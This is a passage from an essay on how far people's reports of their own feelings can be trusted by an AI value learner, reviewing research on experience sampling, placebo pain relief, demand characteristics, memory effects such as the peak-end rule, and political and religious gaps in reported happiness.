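The argument also applies to an AI system, which cannot establish how reliable Ruth's reports are by collecting more of them. It needs other evidence, which will have its own errors. Skidelsky's limit on surveys is less strict than it sounds, though, because he allows that a surprising result could prevail if further interviews and a plausible explanation supported it.

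### When watching a feeling changes it

A value learner might try to capture feelings as they happen by constantly asking people about them. Schooler and colleagues tested how such constant reporting affects people. Their participants listened to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, chosen because its discords make it hard to say whether it is pleasant. One group only listened, another tried to feel as happy as possible, a third moved a slider throughout to show how happy they were, and a fourth did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after, and also set a drawing of a face somewhere between a frown and a smile.

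Using the slider lowered reported happiness on both the numerical scale and the face. Trying to be happy mainly lowered reported mood. The researchers call these results preliminary and don't say how many people took part. They also point out that the slider may have made people more accurate instead of less happy. Those who just listened may have assumed they must feel better, having spent the time on music. The experiment can't show whether people's feelings changed or only their reports did.

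In their other study, 83% of the 475 participants enjoyed New Year's Eve 1999 less than they had expected. Those who had planned a big party fell 2.43 points short of their expectations on a ten-point scale, against 0.9 for those who had planned no celebration. Schooler and colleagues take this as a sign that pursuing happiness can backfire, but high hopes also leave more room for disappointment. In their analysis, each extra point of expected enjoyment went with 0.82 points more shortfall, and so with 0.18 points more actual enjoyment. People who expected more therefore did not have a worse time. Among people with equal expectations, those who planned to spend more time on the celebration enjoyed it slightly less, a smaller result that better fits the idea that pursuing happiness can backfire. The study did not measure how closely people watched their own feelings.

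Brief questions may do less damage than constant ones. Schooler and colleagues report that analysing their reasons made people's ratings of romantic relationships less predictive, much as it did with Wilson's puzzles. But the effect disappeared when people had only three seconds to give the rating. To find out how someone feels, an assistant should probably ask rarely and accept a quick answer.

### Sampling moments with a beeper

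The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method that accounts for many of these criticisms. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random during an ordinary day. At each beep, they note what they were experiencing just before it. Within about a day, an interviewer goes through the notes with them and asks what they were experiencing at each of those moments, steering them away from generalisations and theories about themselves. People tend to be poor at this at first, so they repeat the process over several days and improve with practice.

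The design addresses Schwitzgebel's objection by not relying on untrained introspection. It also reduces the problem with the slider, because people look back at a moment that ended before the beep prompted them to notice it. In *Introspection in Emotion Research*, Lapping-Carr, Krumm and colleagues review the difficulties of describing feelings faithfully. They think a method that keeps to a specific moment, sets aside presuppositions and improves through repetition may be particularly well suited to the task.

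Such sampling can test people's general claims about themselves. If a woman calls herself constantly anxious but describes no anxiety at any of 30 beeps, her claim needs explaining. But the sample can't show that she never feels anxious, because a feeling present for 5% of her waking hours has about a one in five chance of being absent at all 30 beeps (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

The method also cannot prove that any single description is accurate, because there is nothing to check it against. Trained participants may agree partly because they have learned the same way of talking. Someone who has stopped hearing the refrigerator may not mention it, however carefully the interviewer asks. Schwitzgebel granted that training might protect people from error but saw no strong scientific evidence that it does.

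### Which feelings people report best

In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales offers a possible explanation for this mixed record by applying signal detection theory, a standard model of perception, to introspection. According to the theory, people detect a sound or a light more reliably when it produces a strong internal response compared with the background noise in their nervous system.

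As an invented example, suppose that the internal signal varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 3 for strong anxiety, 0.5 for faint anxiety and 0 for none. If a person says "I'm anxious" whenever the signal is above 1, she will say so 98% of the time when her anxiety is strong, 31% when it is faint and 16% when she has none. Now suppose that she thinks of herself as a calm person and says it only when the signal is above 2. She will then say so 84% of the time when her anxiety is strong and 7% when it is faint. Because of her self-image, the learner loses some information about her strong feelings and nearly all of it about her faint ones.

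This fits the cases on which optimists and pessimists agree. People are most reliable about a strong, simple feeling that is present as they speak, such as a sharp pain, and a learner should need a good deal of contrary evidence before overriding such a report. They are less reliable when a feeling is faint. Bramble gives the example of a light brush on the arm, where it can be impossible to tell whether the feeling is slightly pleasant or neutral.

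With mixed feelings, people also have to sort out the parts. If Ruth feels both relieved and guilty about leaving nursing, "fine" and "bad" are each partly true, and a single rating hides the conflict. A diffuse mood is even harder to identify, because it affects everything and may have no clear beginning to make her notice it. For feelings like these, an assistant should let Ruth answer "I'm not sure" and record that separately from "no".

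## Whether expectation changes the feeling or only the answer

Even a report of a strong, simple feeling can mislead a learner if the person expected to feel that way, because the expectation may have changed the answer without changing the feeling. Researchers have studied this problem most closely with placebos, sham treatments such as an inhaler with no drug in it. A placebo has no active ingredient, so any effect on what patients report comes from their expectations or their situation.

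Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, tested 46 people with asthma under four conditions on separate days, in random order: an inhaler of albuterol, a drug that opens the airways; an inhaler without the drug; sham acupuncture; and two hours of breathing tests alone. Patients were to go through the series three times, and 39 finished. The researchers measured how much air patients could force out in one second and asked them how much their symptoms had improved, from not at all to completely.

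| Treatment | Gain in lung function | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 50% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 45% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 46% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 21% |

The placebos improved lung function no more than waiting did, but patients reported more than twice as much improvement with the placebos as with waiting. They reported only five points more improvement with the drug than with the placebo inhaler, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

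Without the untreated visits, all 45 points would have looked like an effect of the placebo inhaler, when 21 of them seem to come from the passing of time and the attention of the staff. Many placebo figures lack this comparison. In *A meta-analysis of pain intensity changes after placebo interventions in facial pain*, Saluja, Kattaa and colleagues (2026) found that patients on placebos in 71 trials reported about 30% less pain on average, but they didn't subtract what would have happened without treatment, so the figure is more useful as an upper limit on the placebo's effect. Fewer than 3% of patients reported a fall of 75% or more, so a report of nearly complete relief probably has some other cause.

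Patients in the asthma trial may have been right when they reported feeling better. The researchers asked about symptoms, and someone can feel less breathless while moving the same amount of air. If the relief was real, a hedonist should count it in full for that afternoon. Lung function matters to welfare mainly because poor airflow can later turn into an attack. *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, a US health agency's note on the trial, gives two goals for treatment, better lung function and less distress. A learner that used only the reports would rate the placebo inhaler almost as highly as the drug and might leave someone without medicine in an emergency. Using only the lung measurements would also be a mistake, because the learner would miss any relief the placebos gave.

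Wechsler and colleagues doubt that patients were just trying to please the researchers, because untreated patients also reported some improvement, though they had no reason to expect any and a wish to please should have led them to report none. This argument isn't very strong, because it doesn't address the 24 points more improvement that patients reported with the placebo inhaler than with no treatment. Most patients given a placebo thought it was a real treatment (66% with the inhaler and 85% with the sham acupuncture), which gave them a reason to answer more favorably than untreated patients. The lung measurements can't settle whether patients felt better, since they don't measure breathlessness.

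### A fake painkiller in a brain scanner

Brain activity might reflect the feeling more closely than lung function does. Pain researchers use neuromarkers, patterns of brain activity that a computer has learned to associate with a state such as pain. Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) used two neuromarkers on 392 people in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, the largest brain-imaging study of placebo pain relief so far.

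The researchers first applied two identical creams to different fingers of each participant. They described one as "Prodicaine, an effective pain-relieving drug" and the other as having no effects. Assistants in lab coats handed out forms listing Prodicaine's side effects, and participants watched a testimonial from a supposed earlier volunteer.

The researchers then used two rounds of conditioning to teach participants to associate Prodicaine with relief. In the first, participants felt no heat. They saw pain ratings that they believed came from earlier volunteers, and these were low for the Prodicaine finger and high for the other. In the second, they felt heat on both fingers. The researchers told them it was always equally hot but secretly made it 3.5 °C cooler on the Prodicaine finger, so the cream appeared to work.

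In the scanner test, participants received ten-second bursts of heat, this time at the same three temperatures with each cream, and bursts of painful pressure. They rated how intense and how unpleasant each one was. Ratings of heat pain were about 30% lower with Prodicaine. The effect size (d), which is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people, was 0.53. Ratings of pressure pain also fell (d = 0.34), although the conditioning had used only heat.

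The first neuromarker, the Neurologic Pain Signature, tracks the signals that reach the brain from a painful stimulus. The cream hardly changed the signature's response to heat (d = 0.04), and the data favoured no effect over some effect by 23 to 1. The signature did respond when the researchers made the heat one degree hotter, which counts against the explanation that it was too insensitive to show an effect. The cream's effect on the ratings was nearly nine-tenths as large as the effect of that extra degree, but its effect on the signature was about an eighth as large and indistinguishable from zero.

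Earlier experiments had similar results. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and colleagues, 2018) combined data from 20 studies and 603 people and found that placebos lowered pain ratings by 0.66 but the signature by only 0.08. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data* (Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues, 2021) searched the whole brain in the same studies and found small, widespread reductions in activity during pain. The analysis could not show whether these reflected weaker pain signals or changes in emotion and decision-making.

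### Less pain, or a lower number

These results may mean that people felt less bad even though the incoming signal was the same. Pain depends on more than the signal; people sometimes notice a cut only after seeing the blood. A participant who trusts Prodicaine may find the heat less threatening, and so less painful. Another possibility is that people partly gave the answers the experiment had led them to expect, since they had just seen a long series of low numbers for the Prodicaine finger.

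The ratings give a small clue. Before the test, the researchers compared intensity to the volume of a song and unpleasantness to how much one dislikes it. If Prodicaine only made the heat less bothersome, participants might have lowered only their unpleasantness ratings, but they lowered both. However, for most participants the two ratings rose and fell almost together from trial to trial, so they may not have separated intensity from unpleasantness despite the instructions.

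Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also used a second neuromarker, the Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature, which is meant to capture what a person's own evaluation adds to pain. It did fall with Prodicaine, by 0.19 for heat and 0.15 for pressure. This is limited evidence that the feeling changed, because researchers trained the marker to predict pain ratings. They took scans and ratings from 137 people, removed whatever the strength of the stimulus and the first signature could explain, and trained the marker on what was left.

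Suppose two people in the training data receive the same heat and both rate it 3 when most people say 5. One feels less pain, while the other feels the usual amount but gives a lower rating than she otherwise would. The computer has only the number 3 in each case, so it may learn patterns that go with feeling less pain as well as patterns that go with settling on a low answer. A later fall in the marker could therefore mean less pain or only a lower answer. If few people in the training data lowered their answers this way, the marker would mostly track pain, but we can't tell from the ratings how many did.

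The timing is some evidence that expectation changes the feeling itself. The researchers measured both markers during the ten seconds of heat, and participants didn't give a rating until three seconds after it stopped. So something besides the act of answering differed while the heat was on. But participants knew they would be asked for a rating, and some were probably choosing a number before the heat ended.

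Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have reported less pain because they thought they were supposed to. They give two reasons to doubt that this explains much. The drop in ratings was about as large as in earlier studies, and people who expected more from the Prodicaine cream did not show a larger fall in the second marker. Neither reason is convincing. The earlier studies gave participants similar hints, so their ratings may contain the same error. And if belief in the cream actually eased the pain, and the marker measures that, the people who expected the most should have shown the largest falls.

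Pain signals may have weakened in a smaller group of people without this showing in the average. People who reported more relief also tended to show larger falls in the first signature, and in Zunhammer and colleagues' 2018 analysis, its estimated fall was 0.22 among people who responded to placebos. However, some fingers are less sensitive than others. If Prodicaine happened to go on a person's less sensitive finger, both her ratings and her signature would be lower there, even if she thought the cream was useless.

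How people acquire an expectation may matter too. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 studies covering 409 people. Placebos lowered pain by 9 points out of 100 when researchers used words alone, and by 12 when they added conditioning. Adjusting for age, sex, baseline pain and differences between studies shrank the gap to little more than one point. Reported relief was more clearly linked to a weaker pain signature when there had been conditioning, though the correlation was small (0.19 in absolute value). Spisak and colleagues add that only studies with conditioning have so far found evidence that placebos release the body's own opioids or alter activity in the spinal cord, but they can't rule out selective publication as the reason. A cautious learner might still give slightly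 more weight to reported relief when the person has seen the treatment work than when they have only heard it praised.

### Experiences that a situation calls for

Psychologists call the hints in an experiment demand characteristics, originally defined in 1962 as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject" (quoted in Lush and Seth, 2022). The lab coats and the testimonial for Prodicaine are obvious examples. People usually treat such cues as a source of false answers, because a participant who guesses what the researcher hopes to hear may say it to be helpful.

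Dienes, Lush and others have proposed that the cues can also change the experience. When given a suggestion under hypnosis, some people sincerely report that they can't move an arm or that they hear music that isn't playing. They produce the experience themselves, but it seems to happen to them. How readily someone does this is a fairly stable trait, and formal hypnosis increases responses to suggestion by only about 10%. Dienes and Lush call this ability phenomenological control. They hypothesise that people also use it outside hypnosis, without realising, whenever a situation calls for a certain experience. If they are right, a participant may correctly guess what the researcher wants, feel it, and report it truthfully.

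Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, tested this mainly with the rubber hand illusion. A participant's hand lies behind a screen, with a rubber hand in view. An experimenter brushes both hands, and if the strokes are in time with each other, many people report that the rubber hand feels like their own. Out-of-time strokes weaken or abolish the illusion, so researchers use them as a control.

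Among 353 students, those who responded more to hypnotic suggestion also reported a stronger illusion. For each extra point on a five-point scale of suggestibility, agreement with statements describing the illusion was 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale. Suggestibility accounted for 9% of the variation between people, and what they expected to feel accounted for 6%. In another part of the research, suggestible people more often reported feeling pain when they watched videos of people who appeared to be in pain.

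These are only correlations. Lush and colleagues tried to show cause and effect by telling some students that out-of-time strokes would produce the stronger illusion. This did not clearly change the students' expectations, perhaps because they found the claim implausible, so the test could not go ahead.

Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reanalysed the data and drew the opposite conclusion. Suggestible students also gave higher ratings for out-of-time strokes. Once Ehrsson and colleagues subtracted those ratings, suggestibility no longer predicted the illusion, and even the least suggestible quarter of the students reported it. The researchers also cite experiments in which the illusion faded as the delay between strokes grew, and disappeared beyond about 200 to 300 milliseconds. That matches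 the window in which the brain combines sight and touch, and they doubt that people's guesses would follow such an exact rule.

Lush and Seth reply that the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of expectation, because people expect more from strokes that are in time. This difference in expectations was about the same at every level of suggestibility. A suggestible student could meet these expectations by producing the experience, and an unsuggestible one by adjusting her answers. Either way, the gap between the two conditions would be the same. Lush and Seth add that, on average, only students in roughly the top third for suggestibility clearly agreed that the rubber hand felt like their own.

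They are right that a control works only if people expect the same from both conditions. But almost any pattern of answers could come from some mixture of produced experiences and adjusted ratings, so the reanalysis gives their explanation only limited support. In *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, Slater and Ehrsson (2022) further analysed the same students and found that the timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as suggestibility or expectation. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020) had already found in a much smaller experiment, reported in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights*, that highly suggestible people reported more ownership of the hand overall, with a similar gap between the two kinds of stroking. The illusion probably depends mainly on sight and touch, with suggestibility raising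 the ratings somewhat.

Both camps allow that some participants' answers may be biased, which is the more important point for a value learner. Ehrsson and colleagues think the link with suggestibility could reflect such a bias, and Lush and Seth accept that some participants respond to demand characteristics in this way. The drop in pain ratings with Prodicaine could also combine changes in feeling with changes only in the answer. One participant may answer 3 because the heat hurt less, and another because she thought 3 was the right thing to say. An average of their ratings can't show how many people answered for each reason.

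### How to tell the difference

The most direct test would be to see whether the second neuromarker falls when people deliberately understate their pain. Researchers could apply no cream and ask participants to rate the heat as though a painkiller were working. If the marker fell as much as it did with Prodicaine, it would be tracking the answer at least in part. If it didn't change, the fall that Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues observed would be much better evidence of less pain. People who understate pain on request may differ from people who do it without noticing, so the test would be more informative if the marker fell than if it didn't.

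Researchers could also compare a placebo with a bare suggestion. *Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement* describes a similar experiment on the rubber hand illusion, which used the suggestion that the arm can't move as a control. For pain, participants might imagine that one finger is numb. *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale* provides a way to sort people by how readily they produce such experiences. If the placebo cream worked mainly for high scorers, and no better than imagining, phenomenological control would be a good explanation of the relief. But high scorers might also just be more agreeable, so this test needs a measure of pain that doesn't rely on self-report.

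Bodily reactions might help show whether a placebo changes the feeling or only the answer. In *Placebo Effect on Pain‐Related Autonomic Responses in a State of Experimentally‐Induced Sensitization*, a placebo cream reduced both pain ratings and skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal. Few people can lower their sweating just to please an experimenter. But a participant who trusts the cream may sweat less because she is less afraid, not because she feels less pain. The experimenter also knew who had received the placebo, which could have influenced the results. Lush and Seth warn that demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what a study expects, can affect bodily measures too. In the rubber hand illusion, people's guesses about how their skin will react match the results that researchers usually get.

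Researchers could also change what they seem to want without changing how much relief participants expect. Someone unconnected with the cream could collect the ratings anonymously, or the researchers could say they hoped to show that Prodicaine doesn't work. They would have to check that participants still expected relief, since the instructions in the rubber hand study had so little effect. If the pain ratings rose back to normal, that would suggest participants had been shading their answers. If the ratings stayed low, politeness would be an unlikely explanation, although participants might still be sincerely misjudging their pain.

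Choices with real consequences can help with that last possibility. After the scan, participants could privately pay to avoid more heat on either finger. Someone whose treated finger really hurts less should pay less to protect it, while someone who reported less pain only to be polite would have to pay more or endure the pain. The first payment might still reflect a belief that the cream works, so the researchers should repeat the offer after several more bursts of heat.

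An assistant can't scan Ruth's brain, but it can avoid creating demand characteristics. If it recommends meditation and then asks whether the session helped, it encourages her to say yes. It would do better to leave meditation out of the question and ask how she feels at varied times, on days when she meditates and days when she doesn't. It could also look for effects she isn't reporting on, such as longer sleep on the days she meditates.

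## How memory and group beliefs shape answers about well-being

Asking Ruth how she feels at varied times also helps because she hardly has to remember anything. If the assistant instead asks how she has felt over the year since she left nursing, she can't feel that year again. She has to work out an answer, and may rely partly on what she believes about herself.

In *Belief and Feeling*, Robinson and Clore (2002) proposed an accessibility model, in which people answer questions about their feelings from whatever relevant information they can most easily reach. In this model, people report a present feeling from the feeling itself and a recent one from memories of particular occasions. When they can't recall enough occasions, or when the question is about their life in general, they rely on general beliefs about what they are like and how such situations feel. Ruth might say that she has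 had a peaceful year because she thinks of herself as a peaceful person, or because she believes a year without night shifts ought to be peaceful.

The time people take to answer supports the model. Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, describe experiments in which Robinson and Clore asked people about their emotions over periods of different lengths. For periods up to the last few weeks, people took longer to answer about longer periods, as they would if they were recalling episodes and combining them. For periods longer than that, they answered slightly faster. They took about as long to answer about the last few years as about the last few months, which suggests they weren't searching their memories.

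Robinson and Barrett then asked 69 students to rate how much they felt each of 60 emotions "in general", as quickly but accurately as they could, and then to fill in a self-esteem questionnaire. Their faster ratings agreed more closely with their self-esteem than their slower ones did. In a later experiment with 44 students, speed made no such difference to ratings of how they felt "right now". The agreement isn't an error in itself, since people with high self-esteem may really have better emotional lives. But a student's emotional life is the same however fast she answers, so the extra agreement in the fast answers probably came from her self-image. A quick answer is therefore fine for how Ruth feels now, but an assistant that asks how she feels in general should give her time to recall particular days.

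Comparisons of men and women show that a general belief can distort how people describe their own emotions. In *Are Women the More Emotional Sex?*, Barrett, Robin and colleagues (1998) asked people to describe their emotional lives in general, then had them rate their emotions in particular social situations over the next week. Men and women differed in their general descriptions, but not in their average momentary ratings. Barrett later wrote in *Stereotypes of emotion in men and women* that women also describe themselves as more emotional than men do when asked about the past two weeks, but that this difference rarely if ever appears in momentary reports. A week of ratings can miss rare and intense episodes, such as grief, that people may rightly include in a general description. But unless women have many more of these episodes than men, a learner that relied on general descriptions would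 mostly learn the stereotype.

### What patients remember of a colonoscopy

Memory can also differ from the original feeling within a single morning. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, studied 682 outpatients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Every minute, patients moved a marker on a screen to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Once the camera was fully inserted, staff opened a sealed envelope that randomly assigned the patient to the usual procedure or a longer one. At the end of the longer one, the doctor left the tip resting in the rectum for up to three minutes, which hurt less than what came before. Nobody told the patients which version they had. After the sedatives wore off, patients rated their total discomfort on a ten-centimetre line.

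| Rating (0 to 10) | Usual procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The two groups' reports of pain during the procedure differed by more than chance would explain only at the end, yet patients who had the longer version remembered it as about a tenth less unpleasant. If every minute counts equally, 27 minutes at an average pain of 3.7 add up to about 100, and three more minutes at 1.7 add 5. The extra minutes therefore slightly increased patients' total pain while improving their memory of the procedure.

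This is a well-known example of the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely neglect how long it lasted. Duration had almost no relation to the patients' memories (a correlation of 0.10). But remembered discomfort was more closely related to the average pain (0.56) than to the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). These measures overlap, since a patient with a terrible peak will usually have a higher average too. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the research on the rule and found a large and robust effect, stronger than that of duration. A learner could reasonably use remembered ratings to compare how painful two dentists are, but not to compare a short visit with a long one.

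Expectations also affect what people remember. *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (Meyvis, Ratner and Levav, 2010) cites a study of holidaymakers who enjoyed a bicycle trip less than they had expected but later remembered enjoying it as much as they had hoped. The paper's own experiments found that people also revise their memory of the expectation. Before the 2008 US presidential election, 73 supporters of John McCain predicted how they would feel a week after a victory for Barack Obama. On a scale from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy), they predicted 1.89 on average and actually felt 2.73. When later asked what they had predicted, they gave an average of 2.44. An assistant that recommends a holiday and later asks whether it lived up to expectations may therefore hear "yes" even if it didn't, because the user misremembers either the holiday or the expectation. Recording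 the prediction when it is made would guard against the second error.

### Whether the lived or the remembered pain counts

It is not obvious which version of the colonoscopy was better for the patients. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies clarify inner workings of minds* quotes Kahneman, who called confusing an experience with the memory of it "a compelling cognitive illusion". Daily Philosophy's *The Memories of Our Experiences* gives the example of a music recording that ends in a screech. The screech spoils the listener's memory, but not the enjoyment he had already felt. By the same reasoning, a better memory does not remove any of the patient's pain, and a hedonist should count the extra minutes against the longer version.

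But how patients remember a colonoscopy can affect whether they return for another, and a repeat examination can catch cancer early. Of those who ranked the procedure as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the mildest. It is less clear whether the longer procedure brought more people back. About 53% of the patients who had it returned, compared with 48% of the others, and the difference was statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history. A hedonist can accept that good memories are useful and still deny that they matter for their own sake, because the benefits of returning, such as a longer life, consist of further moments of experience.

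Desire theorists have more reason to favor memory. In an experiment reported in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, 1993), people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another half minute while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, so on a desire theory the longer trial seems better for them.

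But people may have chosen the longer trial only because they misremembered which one hurt more, and many desire theorists discount wants that depend on a mistake. A learner could show people their own moment-by-moment ratings and ask again. Those who still want the gentler ending care how an experience ends, which a desire theorist should respect, while those who switch to the shorter trial were relying on a faulty memory.

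### Why conservatives say they are happier

When a learner averages many reports, memory errors that differ from person to person partly cancel out, but a shared bias, meaning an error common to everyone who holds a belief, does not. Suppose individual errors on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and a shared belief adds half a point to everyone's answer. Averaging 10,000 answers reduces the typical effect of the individual errors to about 0.02 points but leaves the half-point bias unchanged.

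Political beliefs may affect how people report their well-being. American conservatives have reported more happiness than liberals since 1972. Some researchers think this is because conservatives see inequality as justified and so are less troubled by it. Others point out that conservatives are more often religious and married. In *Conservatives report, but liberals display, greater happiness* (2015), Wojcik, Hovasapian and colleagues suspected that conservatives also describe themselves more favourably. They gave 1,433 visitors to a psychology website a standard life-satisfaction questionnaire and a test of self-enhancement, the tendency to have an unrealistically positive view of oneself. More conservative people scored slightly higher on both life satisfaction (a correlation of 0.10) and self-enhancement (0.16).

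When the researchers took self-enhancement into account, the coefficient linking conservatism to life satisfaction fell from 0.09 to 0.04. They conclude that self-enhancement fully explains the gap, because the remainder could be due to chance. It would be safer to say that self-enhancement explains more than half of the gap, since a small real difference could also remain. In *Conservative Self-Enhancement*, Wojcik and Ditto (2015) also describe the direct evidence on whether liberals or conservatives self-enhance more as mixed. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that thinking well of themselves may make people happier, in which case self-enhancement would affect how people feel as well as what they report.

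To get around this, Wojcik and colleagues looked at behaviour. In 18 years of US Congressional records, Democrats used 13.65 positive emotion words for every negative one, compared with 11.50 for Republicans. In official photographs, members who were more conservative smiled slightly less intensely, including in the muscles around the eyes, which move more in genuine smiles. On Twitter, posts by followers of the Republican Party had 20% lower odds of containing a cheerful word than posts by followers of the Democratic Party. Among 457 people with photographs on LinkedIn, 19% of those who worked for conservative organisations smiled without moving the muscles around their eyes, compared with 10% at liberal ones.

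These differences are small, and critics doubt that they measure happiness. In *Defining the happiness gap*, Van Hiel, Roets and colleagues (2015) point out that politicians present themselves strategically and that left-wing voters particularly like friendly politicians. They also object that all the data are American, and say that the gap in reported life satisfaction is absent in Europe. Wojcik and colleagues replied that the same research gives a correlation of 0.11 for Europe and 0.09 for North America. They added that they had coded the smiles specifically to separate genuine from polite ones, and had found similar results outside politics. The World Database of Happiness, a research archive, excludes their paper for having "no valid measure of happiness". That seems too harsh, because the paper's first study used a standard questionnaire.

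The critics are right that a smile in a work photograph depends on what the workplace expects, and even a genuine smile shows at most how someone felt when the photograph was taken. Someone having a pleasant day may still post angrily about the other party. Wojcik and colleagues warn against concluding that liberals are "objectively" happier. Their results are better evidence that the gap depends on how researchers measure happiness than that either side is happier.

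### Mental health or mood

The gap also depends on the question's wording. Schaffner, Hershewe and colleagues (2025), in *Do conservatives really have better mental well-being than liberals?*, first analysed a survey of 60,000 American adults. On a 100-point scale, very conservative people rated their mental health about 19 points higher than very liberal people. The difference fell to 11 points after the researchers allowed for age, income, churchgoing, recent misfortunes and many other factors.

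They then ran an experiment with 1,000 adults. Half rated their "mental health" and half their "overall mood", both on a scale from poor to excellent. When asked about mental health, conservatives were 11 points more likely than liberals to answer "excellent" or "very good", and 12 points less likely to answer "fair" or "poor". For overall mood, neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

Both groups contributed to the change. Among conservatives, 64% gave their mental health one of the top two ratings, but only 49% rated their mood that highly. Among liberals, 26% rated their mental health as fair or poor, but only 17% rated their mood that low. Schaffner and colleagues suggest that conservatives may see poor mental health as a weakness and so overstate how good their own is. They also suggest that liberals may be more willing to say they have problems because people around them discuss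 mental health more.

Alternatively, both groups may have answered accurately. Mental health is a longer-term condition than mood, and conservatives might cope better with setbacks without being more cheerful. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it changed the question's topic as well as its connotations. Wording also can't easily explain the whole gap. Hanania notes in *Does Therapy Culture Explain the Ideological Mental Health Gap?* that conservatives did better in a survey that mostly avoided the language of mental health, and that the long-running General Social Survey asks about happiness. Researchers could learn more by asking people in both groups about their feelings as they occur, as Barrett and colleagues did with men and women.

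Events can change a whole group's answers too. *Trump's 2024 victory flipped the psychological differences between liberals and conservatives* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 20-week study in which supporters of the Democrats reported lower well-being after Donald Trump won. They may have felt worse, or they may have used questions about their own lives to express their view of the country. A learner that collected ratings only that winter might mistake a reaction to the election for a lasting difference between the parties' supporters.

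### Religion in different countries

Many religions teach that faith brings joy or peace, and some contemplative traditions promise the same to practitioners, so a believer who reports being unhappy may seem to be admitting a failure of faith. In Schaffner and colleagues' large survey, frequent churchgoing was among the strongest predictors of a good mental health rating. *The Religion Paradox* (Diener, Tay and Myers, 2011) examined the link between religion and well-being worldwide using Gallup polls. In countries with hard living conditions, such as widespread hunger and low life expectancy, religious people reported better lives and better feelings than non-religious people. Where conditions were good, the two groups' reports were similar.

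Diener and colleagues link the gap in reported well-being between believers and non-believers to social support, respect and a sense of purpose, which religion seems to provide more of where life is hard. If believers everywhere simply gave the answer their faith recommends, the gap should appear in rich countries too. Gebauer, Sedikides and Neberich (2012), in *Religiosity, Social Self-Esteem, and Psychological Adjustment*, found a related pattern across 11 European countries. Believers described themselves as better adjusted than non-believers only in countries that value religion.

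Respect from neighbours may well make believers happier. But believers may also feel more pressure to appear content where everyone around them is religious, which would produce the same pattern. Gallup's questions about feelings help a little because they ask about the previous day, which people can still remember. The gap between believers and nonbelievers in poorer countries also appears in those answers, so it probably isn't all due to general beliefs about how a religious person's life should go.

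### When the same number means different things

People with identical feelings can give different numbers because they use the scale differently. As a simple model, suppose that

answer = a + b × feeling

where a is how high someone tends to answer and b is how widely she spreads her answers. Two friends both feel 4 on an ordinary morning and 8 at a wedding. If the first has a = 0 and b = 1, she answers 4 and 8. If the second has a = 3 and b = 0.5, she answers 5 and 7. The second looks happier on ordinary mornings and less happy at weddings, though they feel the same. Each friend's own answers still correctly show that she enjoyed the wedding more, as long as she keeps using the scale in the same way. She may not, and people who become disabled, for example, may change what they count as a ten.

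Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that comparisons between groups are unreliable even if everyone uses the scale the same way. Surveys often offer only a few answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and nobody knows how far apart these are.

| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 0, 1, 2 | Average if scored 0, 1, 3 |
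|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 1.05 | 1.35 |

Group A is happier if the steps between the three answers are equal, but group B is happier if the upper step is twice as large as the lower one. We can't tell from the answers alone which scoring is right. The ranking can flip because B has more people at both extremes. If A had more people at the top and fewer at the bottom, no new scoring of the answers could put B ahead.

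Bond and Lang argue that people who give the same answer can still differ in how happy they are. If happiness varies more within one group than within the other, stretching the underlying happiness scale in the right way can nearly always reverse which group has the higher average. They show that several well-known findings depend on assumptions about this scale, including findings about whether men have become happier relative to women.

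Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that a reversal can be possible without being plausible. Most reversals require assuming that people space their answers very unevenly, but the available evidence suggests that the steps between answers are roughly equal. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost every factor they examined.

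The reply is convincing against the claim that all such rankings are arbitrary, but less so when two groups understand the question differently. In Schaffner and colleagues' experiment, conservatives gave more of the highest ratings of mental health and fewer of the lowest, so rescoring those broad categories couldn't reverse the result. But the difference disappeared when the question asked about "overall mood" instead of "mental health." Methods exist to correct for differences in scale use, but a learner first needs some indication that the groups differ.

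### Questions that leave less room for belief

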